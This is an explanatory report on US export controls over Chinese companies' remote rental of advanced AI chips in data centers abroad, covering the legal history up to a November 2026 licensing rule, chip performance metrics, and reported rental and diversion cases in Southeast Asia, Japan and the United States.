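# Chinese companies' remote access to controlled AI chips, and the risk of models that enable mass-casualty weapons or automated cyberattacks

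## What does it mean to use a controlled AI chip by remote access?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction applies to the hardware, but a company can use a chip without owning or receiving it. In the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could rent time on the restricted chips in data centers outside the country, many of them in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required a license for rentals above a set amount of computing power. The dangers listed in the rule include AI models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption.

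Remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically for rent, without receiving the chips or any software or technology along with them. The November 2026 rule does not define the term, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would define it in law as access by a foreign person, over a network, to a US-controlled item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition would cover only uses that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the bill's text as reproduced in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Most everyday cloud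 computing would presumably fall outside it.

There are three separate questions here: whether Chinese companies have this access, whether AI models have the dangerous abilities, and whether anyone has shown that the access led to such a model. Each requires a different kind of evidence, and a firm answer to one does not settle the others.

### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor that is extremely fast at one kind of arithmetic, multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that began in video games. The two mentioned most often are the H100 and the newer B200, both from the American company Nvidia. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs. A cluster is a large number of servers with connections fast enough for them all to work on a single job.

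The most important job here is training, the process that sets an AI model's weights (also called "parameters"). The weights are a very long list of numbers that makes up most of the model, and a comparatively short program uses them. To train a language model, the program reads a batch of text, predicts each next word, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The chips have to keep exchanging their results so that they all work from the same updated weights, which is why developers prefer one tightly connected cluster to the same number of chips spread over many sites.

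Running a model (also "inference") leaves the weights as they are. A user sends a question, and the program computes an answer from the finished weights. A single answer needs a minute fraction of the computing that training took, and one server can often handle it. Serving millions of users, or keeping thousands of copies of a model at work at once, takes a cluster again. So a company might rent chips for either purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule itself, names both training and running as things it means to restrict. (The rule writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules wrote "artificial intelligence". An executive order prescribes the wording, and it implies no particular level of ability.)

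### One rental, step by step

A hypothetical cloud company in Malaysia buys 125 servers with eight H100s each, 1,000 chips in all, and has them shipped to a building near Kuala Lumpur with enough power and cooling. Technicians install the servers in racks and connect them, and the cluster is then ready for customers to rent.

A company in China leases the whole cluster for three months. It is paying for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means raw computing capacity on which the customer runs its own software. The customer gets a set of login credentials, while the Malaysian company keeps the machines powered and replaces the ones that break. The Malaysian company doesn't need to know much about what the customer is computing.

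Its engineers then train the model from China, and no one from the company has to travel to Malaysia. They upload their training code and data to storage in the Malaysian building and start the job. Software on the cluster divides the work among the 1,000 chips. The engineers watch the error fall, periodically save a copy of the weights, and restart from the last copy when a server fails.

When the training run ends, the engineers download the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China, rent chips abroad again to run it there, or publish the weights so that anyone can use them.

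Code, data and commands went from China to Malaysia, and the model weights came back. The chips stayed in Malaysia, where another customer could rent them the next day. This distinguishes remote access from diversion, which is the smuggling of chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Diversion gives the buyer hardware that it can use for years, beyond anyone else's control. A renter depends on the provider, which can shut off the machines at any time. But once the renter has downloaded the weights, closing its account does not affect the copy in China.

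Renting chips remotely may help explain why Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these imports to data centers that served customers in China, but says diversion probably accounted for some of them.

### What export control covers

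The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists what the United States restricts: defense articles, nuclear materials, dual-use goods and technology, and anything that would help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. AI chips are dual-use because they have both civilian and military (or similar) applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

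That statute, the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, regulates "items", which it defines as commodities, software or technology. The definition does not list computing power. For years, BIS therefore treated the sale of computing capacity as outside the EAR. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, it advised that the seller is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. Much of the legal argument about remote access is over whether that position still holds for AI chips.

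Three kinds of event can trigger a license requirement:

- An export, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts.
- A reexport, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. US law can reach such a shipment because the EAR cover US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made products of US technology as well.
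- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or the end user of an item within the same foreign country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016).

In the Malaysian example, the delivery of the servers is an export if they left from the United States and a reexport if they left from another country, such as Taiwan. The lease is harder to classify because no chip has moved, but the definition of an in-country transfer requires only a new use or a new user. BIS relies on this definition in the November 2026 rule when it treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a transfer that needs authorization.

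In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a separate control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau never enforced. The November 2026 rule removes it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). US policy therefore regulates the chips but no longer has a specific control on the model weights produced with them.

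A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. The party that ships or transfers the item applies for it, so in a rental the applicant is the chip seller or the data center operator, not the tenant in China. How hard a license is to get depends on the review policy. For advanced chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for exports to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The presumption also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever the chips are going. Most other applications got a presumption of approval. Under a third policy, case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither approval nor denial.

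Some license requirements depend on where an item is going. The 2023 chip rule largely works this way. It names groups of countries, and a controlled chip going to any of them needs a license regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. In principle, a customs officer can check compliance from the shipping label.

An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's long-standing *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* is a clear example. It applies to every item subject to the EAR, including things that anyone may normally buy. A laboratory refrigerator might need no license if it is going to a hospital. Exporting the same refrigerator to any country requires a license if the exporter knows it will be used to make or stockpile a biological weapon, and BIS will refuse the license if the refrigerator would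 make a material contribution to that effort. The requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and under the EAR "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be used this way.

A destination control on China does not cover the Malaysian rental, because the chips are shipped to Malaysia and stay there. The November 2026 rule covers it in two ways. It requires a license for chips sent to Malaysia too, and it requires one for any destination if the seller knows that a Chinese company will use the chips. The second requirement, an end-use control, is more precise but harder to enforce, because shipping labels don't show who will use the chips remotely.

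### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates chips that require a license from the processor in a laptop. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

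NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists a top speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That speed relies on sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic and that NVIDIA says doubles the standard speed. Without sparsity, the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The calculation is then 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, which matches the National Law Review's value.

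The formula includes bit length so that the choice of number format doesn't change the result. The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, at 989.4 trillion operations per second in the figures Lockwood lists, but 989.4 × 16 is 15,830, which is practically the same result.

A chip meets the main test for control if its TPP is 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A second test in the same entry starts at a TPP of 1,600. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, and the B200's, at about 36,000, is seven and a half times the threshold.

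For a group of chips, BIS adds up the TPP of each chip and calls the sum aggregate TPP. The imaginary cluster of 1,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to require a license. A rack of 72 B200s has about 2.6 million, so five racks would also be over the threshold.

TPP measures how fast chips compute. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which also depends on how long the chips run. At its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, the Malaysian cluster would do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, and half as many chips would do the same in 60 days. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the peak, so both would take longer. A limit on aggregate TPP therefore slows a tenant's large training run but does not limit its total size.

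### The two threats

In US export law, "weapons of mass destruction" are defined by the U.S. Code as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and the systems that deliver them. Missiles count as delivery systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate end-use control for them alongside those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The definition excludes conventional weapons, however many people they might kill. The November 2026 rule lists "advanced conventional weapons" as a separate danger.

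The definition of the cyber threat is less settled. The rule refers to "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", which could also describe the work of human hackers with some help from a chatbot. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act is closer to the specific concern because, according to Latham & Watkins, it covers the training of models capable of conducting offensive cyber operations. In an automated cyberattack, a model carries out most of the steps itself: it looks for weaknesses in the target's systems, writes code to exploit them, breaks in, moves from machine to machine, and steals data or does damage. A person may still pick the target and start the process. If someone asks a model to draft a deceptive email and does the rest by hand, the attack is AI-assisted but not automated.

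## Was it legal to rent controlled chips to Chinese companies before November 2026?

Renting controlled chips to Chinese companies was mostly legal. US export controls did not generally stop a data center outside China from selling computing power to them, even though exporting the chips themselves to China required a license. Lawyers still described the law this way in July 2026, for instance in Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). No statute expressly permitted these rentals. Their legality rested on a few letters from BIS about cloud computing, and on later chip controls that did not clearly mention renting. There were exceptions for weapons and military intelligence, and one provision from 2023 was ambiguous.

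### The cloud computing letters

In October 2008 BIS received a request to explain how the EAR applied to companies that let customers run programs on the companies' machines over the internet. It replied in January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the agency's rules to the facts the requester describes. This letter, BIS (2009), is the source of the view that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. The provider also was not the exporter when a customer downloaded the results, because the customer got the main benefit of the download.

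On this reasoning, the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example could lease out its cluster without asking where the tenant came from. It would not count as the exporter of the model weights either.

The letter also listed some limits. A provider that sends controlled software, or manuals and instructions that are not public, to a customer is exporting them and may need a license. Section 744.6 of the EAR also restricts what Americans do, as well as what they ship. Under the version BIS quoted, a "US person" needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or on missiles in certain countries. BIS confirmed that this covered cloud computing. But the restriction applied only if the provider knew its service would assist such work, and the requester had told BIS that the provider could not see what its customers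 were running.

BIS extended the argument twice. According to Latham & Watkins, it advised in 2011 that a cloud provider needs no export license for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) says that a foreign customer who uses a program on a US server, without downloading it, has not received an export of software. This applied even to some encryption software that would otherwise have needed a license for certain foreign governments.

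These letters were narrow. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and Latham & Watkins point out that the agency never meant the letters as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But companies relied on them heavily. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud providers have for nearly twenty years based their compliance programs on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

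### The chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The first chip controls, issued on 7 October 2022, did not change that understanding. BIS added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to its control list and required a license to send them to China or Macau. It also restricted items for supercomputers there. Chinese companies could therefore still remotely use advanced chips located elsewhere, such as in Singapore or Virginia, and apparently they could also buy them for use abroad through a foreign subsidiary.

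A year later, in October 2023, BIS published a rule that covered the subsidiaries (BIS, 2023). It extended the license requirement to many more destinations. It also required a license for chips going almost anywhere in the world if they were for an entity that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains the headquarters test as a way to stop companies from getting controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

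So a seller now needed a license to sell 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary for its own data center. The seller generally didn't need one if the buyer was Malaysian-owned, because Malaysia, unlike Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, was not on the expanded list of destinations. It was harder to say whether chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China when a Malaysian-owned company bought them to rent to a Chinese one.

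Industry generally assumed that the rule did not cover rentals. The rule did not expressly say that "for an entity" included delivering computing power as a service (National Law Review, 2026), and BIS had not withdrawn its 2009 letter. A note to a neighboring provision, on foreign-made chips, also supported this reading, because it listed purchasers, consignees and end users as examples of the parties whose headquarters mattered. A tenant who logs in from Shanghai is neither a purchaser nor a consignee, though it is arguably an end user.

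BIS's questions to the public are better evidence. In the same document, it asked what "additional regulations" might be warranted for customers who use infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It also asked providers how they would recognize such a customer. BIS probably would not have asked these questions if it thought it had already restricted most of these rentals, though it may have restricted some.

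Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, replied to the questions in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*. CSET's researchers advised against new controls on American companies that rent computing power to Chinese entities. One reason they gave was that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying route, data centers that Chinese cloud providers own outside China. They evidently read the rule as covering chips that Chinese companies own, but not chips they rent from American providers.

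A company trying to follow the law in 2024 would have found little to indicate that the 2023 control applied when, for example, a Malaysian company built a data center for a single Chinese tenant. BIS has since claimed that the control covered such cases all along. That reading has some basis, because it is natural to say that the chips in such a data center are "for" the tenant.

### The proposal to identify foreign customers

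In January 2024, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring US providers of cloud infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It would also have let the Commerce Department impose special measures to keep foreign hackers from using American machines.

The proposal drew on two executive orders. One, from January 2021, addressed hackers who rent American servers. The other, from October 2023, addressed AI and directed the department to make providers keep records and report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

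This requirement to identify customers would not have prohibited any rentals, and it was aimed at US providers, so it would mostly not have affected a Malaysian-owned data center. It could still have mattered indirectly, because several export controls apply only if a provider knows something about its customer. A provider legally required to identify its customers would have found it harder to claim not to have known.

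The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the department seems not to have finalized the proposal. Accounts of the rules for cloud companies by Latham & Watkins in March 2026 and Freshfields in July do not mention a customer-identification duty, though this is not proof. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI part of the proposal but not for the part about hackers.

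### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last attempt, in January 2025, was much broader. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, along with the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, and then made large exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how it would have worked:

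- Companies could ship chips without individual authorization to 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan.
- For many other countries, BIS would presume approval up to a national cap.
- A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.
- Trusted data center operators could get a general authorization to build in many countries. Those with the widest version had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

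Caps and conditions would have affected rented computing power mainly by limiting how many chips reached places like Malaysia, regardless of who rented them. A small cluster could still have been allowed, since the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example were well within one buyer's yearly allowance.

The control on weights would have applied after training, when a Chinese tenant needed to send its finished model to China. For a closed model above the rule's threshold, this would presumably have required a license. A tenant that published its weights would not have needed a license, since the control did not cover open-weight models.

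The AI Diffusion Rule had little practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The formal rescission was to come later, together with a replacement. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) warned that it was unclear what the replacement would require or when it would appear. The replacement took eighteen months, and until then the rule remained on the books without enforcement. Companies renting chips to Chinese customers went back to relying on the older controls.

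### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

On 13 May 2025 BIS also published a two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It explained when those older end-use controls in the EAR, which it called "catch-all" controls, might require a license for chips used in AI training. The statement created no new prohibition, and BIS called it an update to its previous advisory opinions.

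The central condition is "knowledge" that the AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (roughly, the intelligence branches of a country's armed forces). When that knowledge exists, three kinds of activity may need a license:

- Someone sends advanced chips to a cloud provider or another party, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau.
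- A cloud provider already has the chips, and their end use or end user changes so that they will train models for such a company. BIS treats this change as an in-country transfer.
- A US person provides support or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will or may assist the training of AI models for such a company.

The second item differs most from BIS's 2009 letter. In that letter, BIS considered whether the provider had sent anything to the customer and found that it had not. In 2025, BIS considered whether the use of the chips in the provider's racks had changed. A foreign data center operator could therefore need a US license without moving any hardware, if the chips were subject to the EAR and the operator had the necessary knowledge.

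Suppose the Malaysian company leases its cluster to a Chinese online retailer, which trains a customer service chatbot. The lessor knows that the tenant is Chinese and is training a model. Under the statement, that knowledge is not enough to require a license, because nothing suggests a weapons or military-intelligence use.

Now suppose the tenant is a Chinese engineering institute, and the lease says the model will help design nuclear warheads. The company needs a license before it makes the chips available. If it employs an American engineer to keep the cluster running, she may need one too, even though she ships nothing. The chip supplier would also have needed a license if it knew of the plan when it sold the chips.

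Most real cases would be less obvious than either of these. A tenant might describe itself as a software company while its website lists a military intelligence agency among its customers. Awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use would be enough, and in the statement BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding finding out. BIS issued separate guidance the same day listing warning signs and checks. According to National Law Review, the guidance suggested that exporters look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

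Companies that went ahead without a license risked civil or criminal penalties. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to the Entity List, its list of parties that need a license to receive some or all US-controlled items. It said it could add a company that trained models on behalf of Chinese parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no rule. Being listed might be a more serious threat than a fine for a data center operator that depends on Nvidia chips.

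The statement already covered the clearest case of the danger that the November 2026 rule addresses, in which a cloud provider knowingly helps train a weapons model. Its weakness was that it depended on what the provider knew. A general-purpose model has no particular use while it is being trained, and a developer that plans to sell a chatbot may honestly say so. If a weapons program adopts the model a year later, the provider did not know this when it leased the chips. A tenant that plans a weapons use from the start can leave it unmentioned.

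The statement is also only about training, so it gives no guidance on renting chips to run a finished model. Nor does it mention cyberattacks. It would cover a hacking model if the provider knew that a military intelligence agency was going to use the model, but probably not if the user was a criminal group.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been working on a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

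The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would not itself prohibit any rental. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license.

The bill does not say what counts as a "serious risk" under its definition of remote access, which leaves the Secretary of Commerce broad discretion. The definition also covers access on a negligent basis, a lower bar than the knowledge that BIS required in its May 2025 statement.

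Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. It is narrower in several respects, as the descriptions by Latham & Watkins and in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* show. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on BIS's Commerce Control List |
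| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with Hong Kong and Macau |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| Uses | Any that the Secretary finds could pose a serious risk | Examples include training models that help with weapons of mass destruction or can conduct offensive cyber operations |

IAPS supports the bill but objects that the Senate limits it to infrastructure as a service. This would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines and installs its own training software. It would not cover the same company if it used a platform as a service, where the provider manages the machines and supplies the training tools, even though the chips and the resulting model could be identical. IAPS therefore recommends that the Senate add platform services, including managed machine learning services.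 This seems right, since a company could otherwise avoid the control by renting a managed platform instead of bare machines.

The House text may instead be too broad. It appears to include software as a service, meaning finished programs that people use over the internet. If so, BIS could restrict foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips.

IAPS cites a letter in which the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The letter relied on the military-intelligence controls. It was unclear whether using a model online counted as an export, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may and may not do. It does not conclude that Congress should leave software services out.

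The bill's supporters assumed that existing law was not enough. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains AI models by accessing advanced chips remotely. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's later position that it could act without new legislation. McCormick's statement was too broad, given the exceptions for weapons and military intelligence, but it matched what most companies believed about ordinary commercial rentals.

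In July 2026 Freshfields gave the bill a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, either on its own or as part of the annual defense bill. It had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the new BIS rule on 18 November. Unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027, it will expire with the current Congress and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

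## How have Chinese companies rented controlled chips abroad?

Chinese companies have rented controlled chips mainly from cloud companies in Southeast Asia and Japan, and some have rented them inside the United States. There is little doubt about the practice itself, which was mostly legal and which an operator in Singapore openly defended to the Financial Times. The Irish Times carried that story as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Individual deals are harder to verify because no public register lists them and the customers rarely comment. Most of the figures come from newspapers citing unnamed sources, though company accounts, trade records and tender documents confirm a few.

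Some of the firmest evidence is about very small rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon cloud account. The university went through an intermediary and used A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered a similar purchase but did not make it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though some of them may never have got access.

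### INF Tech in Jakarta

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chips' original sale through to the tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, then bought 32 of Aivres's GB200 server racks for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the order came to 2,304. The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and includes the B200. Indosat had them in its Jakarta data center by October 2025.

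The tenant is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. The Journal's sources said that Aivres found this customer for Indosat, and that Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. The racks have an aggregate TPP of roughly 83 million, about seven times the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule.

INF Tech's founder, a Chinese-born American citizen, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The US government put Inspur on a trade blacklist in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Neither the Fudan link nor the Inspur link is evidence that anyone used the Jakarta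 chips for military work.

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, and Nvidia said its compliance team clears its partners before they receive shipments. Lawyers the Journal consulted thought the arrangement was legal. According to the Journal's reporting, the chips were in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, so PC Gamer is wrong to describe them as having made their way to China.

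### ByteDance and Alibaba

In November 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The two companies usually leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The sources gave no chip counts or prices. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment.

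In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would likely cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers. ByteDance intended to use the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide, according to Reuters. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia.

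Nvidia said that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if the builders had complied with US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani also told Reuters that it was in compliance. But an Aolani spokesperson said that the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, a twenty-fifth of what the plan would require. Most of the 36,000 chips were therefore still only planned in March.

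ByteDance had also rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, an American company, for use in the United States. The Information reported this, citing two people who knew of the arrangement, and ServerNews, a Russian technology site, dates the disclosure to 2024. China Telecom, a large state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other American providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States, but these talks may not have led to a deal.

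Chinese companies seem to have rented chips less often in the United States than in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that they prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence inside its own borders. That is plausible, but Carnegie acknowledges that there is much less information about rentals in the United States, so they could be more common than they appear.

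### Tencent and Datasection

According to the Financial Times, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is the main customer of Datasection, a Japanese company that until recently sold data analysis and marketing services. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* gives the details. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a site near Osaka. A second contract, for $800 million, covered a data center in Sydney with the newer B300, and the first 10,000 of those chips were to cost $521 million.

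The Carnegie Endowment describes the two contracts together as a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s. The total matches the contracts, but about two-thirds of the chips appear to be B300s, which were going to Australia rather than Japan.

This case is unusually well documented, though not completely. Datasection announced the purchases itself, as DigiTimes reported, and its accounts show the money it received. According to W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), its revenue for the year to March 2026 was 33.6 billion yen (about $217 million), more than ten times the previous year's. Of this, 30.5 billion yen came through a single intermediary in Tokyo, NauNau Japan. By 18 May 2026, Datasection said it was operating 20,180 GPUs in Japan, Australia and Thailand.

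The accounts do not name the customer behind the intermediary. The claim that it is Tencent comes from unnamed sources, who spoke to the Financial Times and apparently also to Barron's. When Barron's asked, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Datasection said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. It described their purpose only as running AI models, which it said had needed about 5,000 B200s six months earlier and now needed at least 10,000.

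Datasection can end the agreements if US rules on dealing with China change. Its representatives told the Financial Times that demand was so high they could easily find other customers, and that in the worst case the business might stop for about a week.

### Megaspeed and the question of diversion

People most often confuse rental with smuggling in the case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, because investigators suspect that it may have been involved in both. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023. CNN found in trade records that Megaspeed had since bought more than $4 billion in chips and equipment from Nvidia (*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, carried by Scripps News). The New York Times put the figure at nearly $5 billion.

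Part of this hardware seems to have gone into an ordinary rental business. International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* cites the New York Times as reporting that nearly $2 billion worth was in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. CNN separately found corporate filings that connected Megaspeed's subsidiaries to Alibaba through pledges of collateral. The rentals, loan and pledges would not have been illegal in themselves.

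The investigations are about whether Megaspeed sent other chips on to China. The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and questioned its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. This timeline is from a joint statement by the two departments on 16 November 2026, which The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* both describe. As of that date, the departments had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed.

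Singapore is examining shipping declarations in its investigation of companies that exported servers through the country to Malaysia. Police want to know whether the servers later went somewhere else, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, re-exported any chips. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import chips, but since July 2025 Malaysia has required one to export high-performance US AI chips.

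Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, but his trade ministry said that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed and that routine visits to data centers did not amount to clearance. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion, but it had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, it hired an American law firm in November 2026 to inventory its chips but did not say how many it owned. An accurate inventory would be good evidence of whether any chips were smuggled, since those would be missing, while rented chips would still be in their racks.

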